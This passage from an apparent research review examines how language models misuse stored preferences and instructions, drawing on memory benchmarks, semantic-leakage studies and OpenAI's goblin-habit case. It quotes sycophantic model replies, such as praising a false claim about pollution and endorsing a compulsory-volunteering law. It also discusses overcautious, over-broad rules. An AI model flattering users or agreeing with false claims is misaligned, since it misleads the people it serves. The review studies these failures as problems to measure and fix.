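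Even so, RP-Reasoner worked well when the model had one stored preference. When the models chose labels, GPT-4.1's accuracy on Ignore cases rose from 0.26 with the plain prompt to 0.70, and GPT-5's rose from 0.06 to 0.50. In written answers, all four models handled 70% to 78% of the irrelevant preferences correctly. The three larger models lost little accuracy on the Support and Dominate cases, still handling at least 94% of them correctly.

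We can put these rates into the earlier formula for value per request, again with p = 0.3 and g = l = 1. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 handled every relevant preference correctly but also used 93% of the irrelevant ones, which gives a value of 0.30 − 0.65 = −0.35. With RP-Reasoner, it used 28% of the irrelevant ones, and the value rises to about +0.10.

The results with several stored preferences are less encouraging. Feng and colleagues report that, averaged over the four models, accuracy per preference rose by 35% and the severity of errors fell by 26% compared with the best alternative, but nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from requests to which none of the stored preferences applied. On those requests, the models treated at most 22% of the preferences correctly with the plain prompt and 42% to 59% with RP-Reasoner. When the memory mixed relevant and irrelevant preferences, accuracy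 was 57% to 59% with the plain prompt and 51% to 60% with RP-Reasoner. For these mixed memories, RP-Reasoner improved the choice of labels, but the written answers hardly improved.

The researchers also tested the method on failures from a widely used commercial assistant and say that it resolved about 80% of them. It handled 83.4% of the preferences in these cases correctly, but the plain prompt had already handled 54.8% correctly, so the error rate fell by about 63%, from 45.2% to 16.6%. In these cases, telling the model that it could ignore some preferences lowered accuracy to 24.1%.

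### The same assistant with and without a memory

RPEval gives the model the preferences directly. In products with a longer history, a separate memory system often chooses what the model sees. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, compared models with and without such a system on 1,700 requests. They took the histories of 20 users from LoCoMo, an existing collection of long conversations, and had a model write requests that would tempt an assistant to misuse what it remembered. The requests cover three faults:

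- Irrelevance (418 requests) means bringing the user's life into an answer that doesn't need it. Most of these requests are far from the user's interests, but 100 "baiting" ones resemble them on the surface. For example, a basketball player asks how a friend who pulled a muscle while jogging can recover.
- Sycophancy (400 requests) means agreeing too readily. The user states a false fact, makes an extreme claim about values, or asks the assistant to remember something she never said.
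- Repetition (882 requests) means giving similar answers to different questions on one topic. The score is one minus the average similarity between the answers.

Hu and colleagues tested six models, each without memory and with four memory systems. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. With memory, the average score was between 26.2% and 61.1% lower than the same model's score without it. Plain retrieval, which looks up past passages similar to the request, lowered scores the least in all six models. Systems that extract and organise facts about the user lowered them more.

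The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini with plain retrieval and with MemU, one of the more elaborate systems. The last column shows the results with a filter added.

| Test | No memory | Plain retrieval | MemU | MemU with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, distant topic | 99.9 | 77.6 | 38.0 | 79.5 |
| Irrelevance, baiting | 99.6 | 59.0 | 37.4 | 49.8 |
| Sycophancy, facts | 81.0 | 38.6 | 37.8 | 51.0 |
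| Sycophancy, values | 83.4 | 43.4 | 47.6 | 49.6 |
| Sycophancy, false memories | 68.5 | 26.8 | 22.3 | 26.4 |
| Repetition | 71.9 | 63.3 | 54.0 | 63.2 |

Part of the drop follows from the design. A model that knows nothing about the user can't mention her hobbies in an answer, so a score near 100 for irrelevance without memory was almost guaranteed. The selection of requests also widened the gap. Annotators imagined themselves as the user and compared a reply written with memory to one written without it. Hu and colleagues kept a request only if the reply with memory seemed inappropriate by comparison, which left 1,700 of 4,289 candidates. The scores therefore measure how models handle requests known to cause trouble. They don't measure how often a user would meet the problem in a normal week.

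The largest reported drop, 61.1%, is also hard to reproduce. The reported average for Qwen3-235B falls from 81.15 without memory to 31.58 with a system called MemOS. Weighting the three faults equally, and the subtypes equally within each, gives the same 81.15 without memory but about 37.1 with MemOS. The drop would then be 54%, which is still large.

The sycophancy results are stronger evidence of harm, because a model without memory can also agree with a false claim. GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 on facts without memory and less than half that with either memory system. One user who loved gardening asked whether gardening could remove all of a city's pollution within a week. The model called this "such an interesting point" and praised her passion for plants. False memories were a problem even without a memory system, since the other five models all scored below 45 on them.

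The prompt may have encouraged some of this agreement. It described the model as the user's friend and instructed it to use her memory and personality, where relevant, to make the reply "personalized and engaging". The scores are also somewhat uncertain, because GPT-4o-mini rated irrelevance and sycophancy, and its ratings had a correlation of only about 0.68 with those of human annotators.

Some of the requests also have no clear right answer. A user with several stored memories about her dogs asked for a fun way to spend a free afternoon, and the model suggested taking them to the park. The judge gave the reply 0.2 out of 1. The preference could reasonably be labelled Support in RPEval's terms, and the reply would have been fine if it had included ideas without dogs.

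### What memory systems pass on, and what filters catch

The memory systems supplied entries even for requests that had nothing to do with the user's past. Hu and colleagues allowed up to five entries per request, and many of those retrieved for unrelated requests were not very similar to the question. A stricter similarity requirement would not solve the problem, because the entries retrieved for baiting requests were very similar to those requests. Feng and colleagues found the same weakness when they used a standard similarity measure to choose between their three labels. This method was right in only 30% of the cases that called for Ignore.

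Hu and colleagues then looked at attention, the weights that a model gives to earlier parts of its input as it produces each word. In Qwen3-8B, the only model they examined this way, memory received more than twice as much attention as the user's request, after adjusting for length. Attention isn't a direct measure of influence, so this alone doesn't show that memory caused the bad answers. Some of the attention may also have been due to instructions in the memory text. In one example, the user asked for budgeting advice. The memory listed plans to adopt a child, a love of painting and a habit of running, and included an instruction that the response must not violate any of the user's preferences.

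They also tested five ways of cleaning up memories or answers, with two models and four memory systems. Some methods removed or condensed irrelevant memories, and one had the model criticise and rewrite its first answer. The filter in the table gives the model several worked examples of removing irrelevant memories. It more than doubled MemU's score on distant topics but barely changed its score on values. The filter checks whether a memory relates to the request, and a user's love of animals does relate to a claim about animal shelters, but the model is wrong to treat it as a reason to agree.

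Hu and colleagues conclude that no method greatly reduced these errors without harming personalisation, which they measured with LoCoMo's questions about what users had said. With MemOS, the same filter lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on those questions by 8.5 points. But the conclusion doesn't hold for MemU, where a simple instruction to remove irrelevant memories raised the OP-Bench average from 40.5 to 52.9 while the LoCoMo score stayed at about 57. LoCoMo measures recall of facts, so it doesn't show whether a filter makes a model leave out a preference that the user wanted it to apply. On average, the five methods added between one and four seconds to each reply.

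### When a user's attitudes differ by domain

These errors matter most to people whose attitudes differ between parts of their lives. In one RPEval case, a user who enjoyed challenging routes when travelling asked for a family-friendly drive with a child. GPT-4.1 suggested three kilometres of unpaved road, a hike along a wild section of the Great Wall and a trek through a stream. It applied the user's attitude to risk on holiday to a decision about a child's safety. Weber and colleagues found that attitudes to risk vary by domain, so a stored note that someone "likes a challenge" is weak evidence outside the setting where she said it.

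Narrowed suggestions can be hard for the user to notice. The parent who received high-protein recipes could have cooked any of them, and would not have seen the simple vegetable dishes that the model left out. If the user chooses from the narrowed list, a product may store that choice as further evidence of the preference. The repetition scores also suggest a related loss of variety, since answers to different questions became more alike once the model had a memory.

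Assumed agreement on values is more serious. One user in OP-Bench loved animals but had never volunteered at a shelter. She suggested that the law should require everyone to volunteer at one, and GPT-4o-mini replied that her view made total sense given how much she loved animals. Many people love animals and would oppose such a law. A reply that infers a user's political views from her love of animals doesn't help her test an opinion, and she may mistake it for independent support.

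Other answers are merely intrusive. When a user called Evan asked about the role of young voters in elections, GPT-4o-mini compared their votes to the "small healthy swaps" he was making in his life and asked whether his kids were paying attention to political issues. These details wouldn't embarrass Evan, but a model that answers this way could also bring up a user's divorce or illness when asked about elections.

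### What users report

Models assigned most of the scores in both benchmarks, and annotators checked the data. Studies with real users are smaller, and their results are more mixed.

The clearest complaints come from interviews in *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) with 14 users of AI companions, eight of whom were interviewed specifically about memory. One user said she wanted an iced drink to cool down, and the companion reminded her not to have anything cold. Another was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked whether she was okay, because she had been in a low mood two days earlier. A third had deliberately started a new conversation and didn't want an earlier personal issue to come up in the new task. In each case the companion remembered correctly but used the memory at the wrong time.

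The same people valued memory when it suited the request. One liked being asked whether the batch of jasmine she had made last time had dried. The user who wanted a fresh start was also frustrated at having to repeat instructions in an image-generation task. Guo and colleagues present these as individual experiences and do not estimate how common they are. They also tested a prompt meant to improve memory use. Two judge models preferred its replies by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points, but no users rated them.

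*Biased or Personalized?* (2026) studied how 20 participants reacted to ChatGPT's memory in software tasks. They generally liked personalisation when it saved effort or supplied relevant background, and disliked it when irrelevant information carried over into unrelated tasks. The study reports a preference for memory limited to a project over memory about the person.

Users also complain about forgetting. In *PAIR* (2026), a study of a companion that responds to users' emotions, one participant found that it had overgeneralised, turning activities mentioned as occasional during setup into recurring assumptions. Twelve participants reported that the companion forgot things, and nine said that their corrections didn't last or that they had eventually stopped correcting it.

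Some users want chatbots to remember more. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) tested a stress-management chatbot with and without memory of measurements from a wearable device. Only participants who used the version with this feature praised the chatbot's memory or use of data. One participant who used the other version wished that it had a long-term memory and could look for patterns of stress in past conversations. Both groups wanted the chatbot to remember more of their conversations. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), one participant didn't want the chatbot to bring up a topic again after she had vented about it, while another wanted it to keep every memory. A third suggested blocking some memories for a time and restoring them later, because people's feelings about the past change.

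The largest study is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial by Google DeepMind in which 992 people discussed relationships with a model once a day for five days. One group's model received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a survey, and the third's received no personal information. Participants' ratings of the model's competence, usefulness and closeness to them depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. A strong general dislike of memory would probably have lowered those ratings. But every conversation was about relationships, so information from earlier days was usually relevant, and the trial couldn't show how people react when a model uses information from one part of their lives in a conversation about another.

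## Why an instruction that does not apply still shapes the answer

When a user called Evan asked about young voters, GPT-4o-mini brought up healthy changes in his life that had nothing to do with the question. Errors like this have at least three plausible explanations. Words in a prompt may make related words more likely, whether or not they matter (association). Training may reward models for applying what they are told, but rarely for leaving it out (training incentives). Or a model may treat a note as important because somebody put it in the prompt (presumed relevance). All three could be true at once. Association has the strongest evidence, but it can't explain every case.

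### Association

In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this effect semantic leakage. When they asked GPT-4o to complete "He likes yellow. He works as a", it answered "school bus driver". They wrote 109 such prompts, each with a control prompt that left out the irrelevant concept, and tested 13 models from OpenAI and Meta. Each pair of answers scores 1 if the answer to the prompt with the concept is closer in meaning to that concept, 0 if the control answer is closer, and 0.5 for a tie. The average score is the Leak-Rate, which should be about 50% if the concept has no influence.

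All 13 models scored above 50% on all three automatic measures of similarity, with averages between 61% and 86%. Human annotators found slightly less leakage. For Llama 3 70B Instruct, their judgements gave a Leak-Rate of 67%, compared with 71% to 77% from the automatic measures. The Leak-Rate measures how often answers move towards the concept, not how far, so a high score doesn't mean a reader would notice the shift.

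Since the two prompts in a pair differ mainly in the concept, this is good evidence that the concept causes the shift, but it is less clear why. The model might be inferring a personality, for example that someone who likes yellow would enjoy driving a yellow bus. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this in *Guilt by Association* with prompts about two different people, such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still scored above 50%, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about one person.

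Chen and colleagues conclude that their experiment rules out the idea that models leak because they are building a profile of one person. It does show that leakage doesn't need such a profile. However, a human reader who learns about Henry's koalas just before a question about Michael might also look for a connection. The experiment therefore doesn't separate association from presumed relevance.

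The second experiment used even weaker connections. The prompt mentioned that someone had walked past a cosmetics store, and the test was whether the next word was more likely to be "she" or "he". Across four base models, which had learned to predict text but had no chat training, such details multiplied the odds of the stereotyped gender by about 1.9, compared with about 2.2 when the person shopped at the store. Rewards for following instructions can't explain this, because these models never received any. But writers seldom mention a shop for no reason, so a model trained on their writing may learn that details tend to matter. It may be hard to tell whether a base model is following an association or treating the detail as relevant.

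Larger models do not always leak more. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) compared four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The smallest generally leaked least, but the 3-billion model leaked more than the 7-billion one in three of four comparisons, mostly because it repeated the concept from the prompt. The two smallest often wrote the same continuation for different prompts. For example, the 0.5-billion model continued with a tree in the yard whether the house in the prompt was black, green, brown or orange. Like Mistral 7B in BenchPreS, these two models avoided some errors because they made little use of the context.

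### Instructions not to mention something

Association can explain why a liking for strong rhythms affects a request for sleep music, but not why the party invitation had no emojis. Mentioning emojis in a prompt should, if anything, make them more likely. To over-apply a prohibition, a model has to act on the negation as well as on the thing prohibited.

Older models often mentioned a forbidden topic even when the prohibition applied. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) told models to avoid one topic and discuss an alternative, such as British universities instead of American ones. The instruction slightly raised the rate at which OpenHermes-7B mentioned the forbidden topic, from 33% to 36%. It left OpenHermes-13B's rate at 34% and lowered GPT-4's from 33% to 13%. The researchers chose conversations likely to bring up the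 topic, and some users asked about it directly, so a model that mentioned it may have been answering the question.

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) tested newer models. They gave each model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The same model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that matched a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

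| Model | Told not to reveal the word, in the system prompt | Told not to reveal the word, in the user's message | Told to avoid all associations, in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 88.6% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 79.5% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 93.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 86.9% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 55.5% | 8.8% |

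None of the stories contained the secret word, but many contained its themes. When the secret was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. The secrecy instruction still had some effect. Without it, the guesser was right 97% to 100% of the time for every model in the table except Opus. For Opus, the guesser was right 78% of the time with or without the instruction.

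The stronger instruction, to avoid everything associated with the secret, reversed the signal. When the secret was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who throws a plate at the wall and drives at over ninety. A score below 50% partly reflects obedience, since the prompt asked for a story completely unrelated to the secret, but it also shows that banning one concept can change a story's plot and mood. Sonnet set at least ten of its fifteen stories under this instruction in a lighthouse, but when "lighthouse" was the secret, it wrote about a hospital waiting room.

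Holtzman and West suggest that a model has to attend to a word to avoid it, and that this attention lets the word influence everything else. They support this with an experiment in which they told models to focus on a decoy word. With Llama 4, the guesser's accuracy for the real secret fell to 51%, and it identified the decoy 71% of the time. This fits their explanation, but they didn't measure attention. Hu and colleagues measured attention in their work on memory, but their result was only correlational.

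Leakage rose with model size in this test too. The Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no leakage, while the one with 70 billion reached 84%. But by default each model did its own guessing, so the small models may have leaked themes they could not recognise.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, studied three small open models. They trained simple classifiers to detect a concept from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The concept was much easier to detect after an instruction not to mention it than when it was absent from the prompt. It was easier still to detect after an instruction to include it, so the prohibition did not consistently make the concept more prominent than an ordinary mention would. In Llama-3.1-8B, the forbidden words disappeared from the output, but the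 text stayed slightly closer to the concept in meaning, by less than a quarter of a standard deviation.

Some of the internal result is unsurprising, because several of the measurements averaged activations over the whole prompt, and a prompt that says "Do not mention white bear" contains the words "white bear". Ramnauth and Scassellati describe their evidence as correlational, so it doesn't show whether the lingering concept affects the answer, helps the model avoid the forbidden words, or does neither.

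### Training incentives

Models learn how readily to apply an instruction partly from what training rewards. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) describes IFEval and IFBench, two well-known tests of instruction following, as measuring whether models can follow explicit constraints. If every constraint in such a test is meant to apply, a model that applies constraints to everything loses no marks for doing so. The test then measures how often a model applies an instruction when it should, but not how often it applies one when it shouldn't, and training towards a high score would not teach the model when to leave an instruction out.

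A calculation with invented figures shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 95% of the instructions in a model's training apply to the request they come with, and wrongly applying an instruction is as bad as wrongly ignoring one. In training, the model should then ignore an instruction only if the clues in the request are more than 19 times as likely for an out-of-scope request as for an in-scope one (0.95/0.05). Now suppose only 30% of a real user's requests are in scope. For her, the model should apply the instruction only if the clues are at least 2.3 times as likely for an in-scope request as for an out-of-scope one (0.7/0.3). A model that keeps the policy it learned in training will apply her instructions too often, even if it reads every clue correctly.

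Gonen and colleagues found that chat versions of Llama leaked more than their base versions. They suggest, but did not test, that fine-tuning favours answers that seem informative rather than generic, and that picking up details from the prompt makes an answer seem more informative. The difference is fairly small. On one measure, the five base models average 70% and their chat versions 75%, so most of the leakage above the chance level of 50% was there before chat training.

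Stephan and colleagues provide better experimental support. Mistral over-applied instructions much more after DPO alone, which used only in-scope requests, than after C3PO, which also used out-of-scope ones. One-sided training examples can therefore cause over-application. But they trained the model on one instruction at a time, which is quite different from teaching a model to follow instructions in general.

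Training can also tie a behaviour to the presence of an instruction. Castricato and colleagues fine-tuned OpenHermes-13B on pairs of answers, one mentioning the forbidden topic and one avoiding it. The model's mention rate fell from 34% to 15% when the instruction was present and stayed at 34% when it was absent. They did not test whether a model told to avoid American universities would also avoid Canadian ones, and they list this kind of spread as a question for future work.

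### Presumed relevance

Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker says things for a reason. A model trained on human writing may similarly treat everything in its prompt as relevant, so that a user's stored preference for jokes affects a loan application simply because it is in the prompt. Product templates like the one in BenchPreS can encourage this.

Testing this would require changing what a model is told about a note while keeping the note the same. The selective prompt in BenchPreS came close. It removed most of Gemini 3 Pro's misapplications while leaving every preference in the prompt, so the presence of those words can't fully explain the errors. But the prompt also told the model to suppress unsuitable preferences, and the model may have followed that instruction without changing any assumption about relevance. With the milder hint in RPEval, the larger models still used nearly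 all the irrelevant preferences.

The position of the text matters too. In the secret-word experiment, moving the secret from the system prompt to the user's message increased the guesser's accuracy for all five models in the table, by between 1 and 16 points. This could be because the user's own message is more likely to be relevant to the story she wants. But the move probably also brought the secret closer to the writing task, which could strengthen association, and it may have weakened the secrecy instruction.

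Camassa and Shiller gave models conversations in which earlier answers contradicted the user's instruction. In one version, the user explained that she had scripted those answers. With this explanation, five of six models followed the instruction more often, but Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100% to 52%. The average gain was 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −25 to +41, so it could easily be due to chance. The explanation also reminded models to follow the instruction, which might have helped by itself.

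Some of the models' written reasoning resembles presumed relevance. In one case, the user asked Hermes-4 70B for Russian translations, but the 43 scripted answers were in French. The model wrote that the user might have wanted French and that the instruction was a mistake. In another case, it concluded that it should answer "USA" and then answered "EU", so its stated reasoning is a poor guide to what caused its answer. Reasoning also raised both rates in BenchPreS. That would fit a model that tries to use everything in its prompt, but other explanations fit equally well.

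### When instructions lose

The main experiment by Camassa and Shiller shows that instructions often don't override everything else in a prompt, so over-application needs further explanation. A user told the model to do something in every answer, such as output "USA", but the next 1 to 50 answers were scripted to do something else, such as output "EU". The researchers tested 13 models on 16 instructions and checked which behaviour each model followed when it then wrote its own answer.

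When the answer was a fixed phrase, models followed the instruction 27% of the time on average, ranging from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. When they had to write varied answers, such as translations or code, the average rose to 43%. A follow-up with three models suggests that the variety of the answers explains the increase. Models followed the instruction 57% to 69% of the time when they ignored the question and wrote a few sentences of random facts, but only 43% of the time when they had to read each question and classify it with a one-word label.

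The content of the instruction also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to state something true or in line with its training, such as "I love being helpful", 87% of the time, but followed instructions to state the opposite 6% of the time. Reasoning helped both models tested with it. On the tasks with varied answers, it raised GPT-5.2's rate from 57% to 92%.

Every instruction in this experiment applied to every question, so the failures are under-applications. The experiment can't show how often the same models would apply an instruction outside its scope. It does show that a model's earlier answers can affect its next answer more than the user's instruction does, which suggests another source of over-application in long conversations. If a user says "no emojis" and the model writes twenty work emails without them, those emails form a pattern. If she then asks for a party invitation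 and the model leaves out emojis, it may be continuing the pattern rather than applying the instruction. This can't happen in a new conversation that contains only a stored note.

The researchers tested three versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, each from a later stage of training. On the tasks with varied answers, the version with only supervised fine-tuning followed the instruction 4% of the time. After DPO the rate was 22%, so preference training gave instructions more influence in this model. Reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards had no visible further effect, although such rewards suit formatting constraints well and are therefore a plausible cause of over-application. A version that gives instructions more weight might also apply them too widely, but this comparison did not test that.

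### Experiments that would separate the causes

A useful experiment would pair a preference with a request it doesn't fit, such as a liking for jokes with a request for a letter to a lender, and then change one thing at a time. The table gives the result each explanation would predict if it were the only cause.

| Change | Association | Training incentives | Presumed relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
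| Replace the preference with a neutral fact about jokes | Little change | Far fewer jokes in the letter | Fewer jokes if the fact seems unrelated to the letter |
| Describe the same note as copied in automatically, or as chosen for this letter | No difference | Little difference | Many more jokes when chosen for this letter |
| Train the same base model on more cases where an instruction should be left out | Little change | Fewer misapplications | Fewer misapplications if the model learns that notes are often irrelevant |

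The label test is the easiest to run and probably the most informative. The labels should be the same length and neither should include instructions for the model, which would avoid the problem with the BenchPreS prompt. Researchers should repeat the test with a prohibition, because the two explanations then predict opposite errors. A note that says "no emojis" should make emojis more common if association is the main cause, and less common if the model is applying the instruction too widely.

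To test the effect of training, researchers would train two copies of one base model on the same number of examples, but only one copy would see many cases where the right answer ignores an instruction because it does not apply. They would then use instructions that neither copy saw in training to measure how often each copy follows instructions that apply and how often it misapplies those that do not. They would need both rates because a copy that followed fewer instructions overall would also misapply fewer.

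Experiments on a model's internal activations could show whether a lingering concept affects the answer. Ramnauth and Scassellati name direct interventions on activations as a next step, and *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) proposes looking for the specific circuits that process a "do not mention" instruction. For example, researchers could weaken the internal representation of jokes while a model writes the letter. If the jokes remained, that representation was probably a by-product rather than their cause.

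To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the misapplication rate from 40% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level, these tests need about 350 independent cases in each condition. The label experiment by Camassa and Shiller had only 15 trials for each model at each conversation length. BenchPreS has more than enough cases where a preference should be left out, but they involve only ten fictional users, so they are not fully independent.

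## When behaviour trained for one condition spreads to others

A model uses the same weights for every request, so training that makes a style more likely under one instruction can also make it more likely without that instruction, even for users who never gave it. For this reason, C3PO's loss included terms for preserving other behaviour. If a saved preference for jokes spoils a letter to a lender, deleting the preference should keep jokes out of the next letter. An error caused by training can look the same, but it remains after the instruction is removed.

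A user can't delete a habit that the model learned in training. The developer can retrain the model, but must first work out which part of the training caused the habit. OpenAI had to do this when its models kept mentioning goblins.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional ChatGPT feature that let users choose a personality. The system prompt for one option, "Nerdy", described an enthusiastic mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language" and enjoy the strangeness of the world. This prompt was in effect a standing instruction only for conversations with users who had chosen Nerdy. OpenAI also used a reward designed to encourage this personality during reinforcement learning.

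OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly after it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not especially alarmed at the time, but the increase after GPT-5.4 was larger. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists some of the phrases users reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins."

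A second investigation found that Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere. Much of this difference could be ordinary instruction following, since the Nerdy prompt asked for playful language. The other third of the mentions appeared in responses to people who had not chosen Nerdy.

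OpenAI then compared answers from its reinforcement learning runs that contained creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The Nerdy reward stood out because it scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them in 76.2% of the audited datasets. A reward with no preference would do this in about half. The company doesn't report how many datasets it audited or how large the score differences were.

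This explained the goblin mentions under the Nerdy prompt, where the reward applied, but not the ones elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training, with and without the prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions.

The equal proportions suggest that the model hardly learned to tie the habit to the prompt. A language model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to a rare word's score multiplies its probability by about the same factor in any context. For example, training might double the number of mentions per thousand answers from 50 to 100 with the prompt and from 1 to 2 without it (invented figures). The word would still be 50 times as common with the prompt, as it was before training. If the model had learned to increase its use of the word only for Nerdy users, the rate without the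 prompt would have stayed at 1.

All of this is OpenAI's own analysis, and it gives few absolute rates. The audit makes the Nerdy reward the most likely cause, but another reward that applied in both conditions could also have raised both rates. The cleanest test would be to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward and see whether mentions of goblins still spread, but OpenAI reports no such run. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports that LMArena, a site where people compare anonymous models, also found that GPT-5.5 used more of these words. This supports OpenAI's description of the habit but isn't evidence about its cause.

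### How the model's own answers re-entered training

OpenAI thinks that a feedback loop helped the habit to spread:

1. The reward favoured a playful style.
2. Some of the answers with high rewards contained a distinctive tic, such as "little goblin".
3. The tic became more common in the answers that the model wrote during training.
4. OpenAI used some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
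5. The fine-tuned model became still more likely to produce the tic.

The fourth step could remove the link to the original instruction. If OpenAI reused Nerdy answers without the Nerdy prompt, it in effect did context distillation by accident, training the model to behave as if the prompt were still there. The company doesn't say whether the prompt stayed attached. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

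GPT-5.5 provides the best evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with this model, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy responses.

It is less clear that reusing a model's answers makes a habit stronger with each round. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, and then trained each new model on the previous one's output. They counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth round or later, it scored at least 15 points out of 100 higher than in the first model with the trait. This happened in only 12 of 270 trials when the output was free-standing documents. Amplification was also rare and fragile with chat answers. In one case, 24 starting examples led to amplification,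 while 26 made the trait fade almost completely.

Preference training, by contrast, made traits grow reliably, in some runs to an extreme. Roe and colleagues used DPO to make a model prefer its latest answers over the original model's, starting each round from the previous round's weights. When each round started from the original weights instead, the growth mostly disappeared.

The supervised tests had no reward favouring the trait between rounds, but OpenAI's loop did. The reward may therefore have strengthened the tic, while supervised fine-tuning mainly passed it on to the next model. The experiments used fairly small models and far less data than OpenAI does, so they can't show how much each step contributed.

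### The fixes, and a new blanket rule

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of "goblin" from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Given the figures above, switching off the personality's prompt would remove about two thirds of them even if the weights stayed the same. To change later models' weights, the company removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data.

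OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of the goblin references. Employees testing the model in Codex, the company's coding agent, noticed them at once, so OpenAI added an instruction to the agent's prompt. The instruction, which Willison (2026) reproduced on 28 April, forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other animals or creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query."

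OpenAI responded to a habit that had spread too far with a standing instruction that is itself very broad. In Schauer's terms, the instruction is over-inclusive because it covers every animal, even frogs, which OpenAI had found were mostly mentioned legitimately. Someone who asks Codex for placeholder names in a children's game might like a few animals, but it isn't obvious that the animals would meet the instruction's standard of relevance. The instruction is also under-inclusive, since the same reward may have encouraged other tics that don't mention creatures. One advantage of this temporary patch over retraining is that people can remove it. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins.

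### Can a narrow rule change a model's self-image?

In the goblin case, the trained behaviour itself spread to other conditions. Anthropic worries about a less direct kind of spread, in which a model trained on a rule also picks up an attitude that would explain the rule. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 document on how it wants its models to think and behave, gives the example of the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". If Anthropic trained Claude to follow this rule even in unusual cases where it doesn't serve the person, the company argues, Claude might generalise the lesson to "I am the kind of entity that cares more about covering myself" than about meeting that person's needs.

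We can apply Bayes' rule to this argument by treating the training examples as evidence about what sort of assistant would write them. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.9 that the assistant cares about the user and 0.1 that it mainly protects itself. Both kinds of assistant would recommend a professional when a user is in danger, so an example of this doesn't change the probabilities. But if recommending a professional would be useless, a caring assistant might still do it 5% of the time and a self-protective one 90% of the time. One example of this useless advice raises the probability of self-protection to about 0.67, and a second raises it to about 0.97.

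These figures are invented, and nobody has shown that training works by such a calculation. But the illustration shows why the unusual cases matter so much to the argument, and why Anthropic wants to explain the rules it does use. If a training example said that the law required this service to recommend a professional, a caring assistant would recommend one too, so the recommendation would no longer be evidence of self-protection.

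Anthropic's "present understanding" is that training a model on narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's sense of who it is. If so, narrow training should change a model's general outlook, and training that includes the reasons for a behaviour should generalise better than training on unexplained behaviour. Researchers can test these two predictions separately.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the first in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. They started with a version of Mistral-7B trained only to be helpful and fine-tuned copies of it on 1,000 examples each. Half were ordinary helpful answers. The other half were safety examples, in which another model had revised the answer to a harmful request so that it followed one of four short constitutions. Three of the constitutions drew on ethical theories (consequentialism,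 duty-based ethics and virtue ethics), and the fourth described an assistant subordinate to humans. For some copies, all 500 safety examples came from one narrow category, such as harassment.

The narrowly trained copies became safer on a general benchmark, including in categories that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. Their stated general beliefs also shifted to match their training. A copy trained narrowly on consequentialist answers, for example, agreed significantly more with consequentialist statements than with duty-based ones. However, the training answers had been revised using a whole ethical theory, which is very different from one rule about therapists, and the broad effect was mostly welcome. The model, Mistral-7B, is also old and small.

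*Tell Me About Yourself*, by Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), shows that training a model on actions can change how it describes itself. They fine-tuned models on behaviours such as making risky economic choices, and the models could describe what they had learned even though the training examples never described the pattern. But these were accurate descriptions of a habit, which is weaker evidence than a model mistakenly attributing a broader trait to itself, as Anthropic fears.

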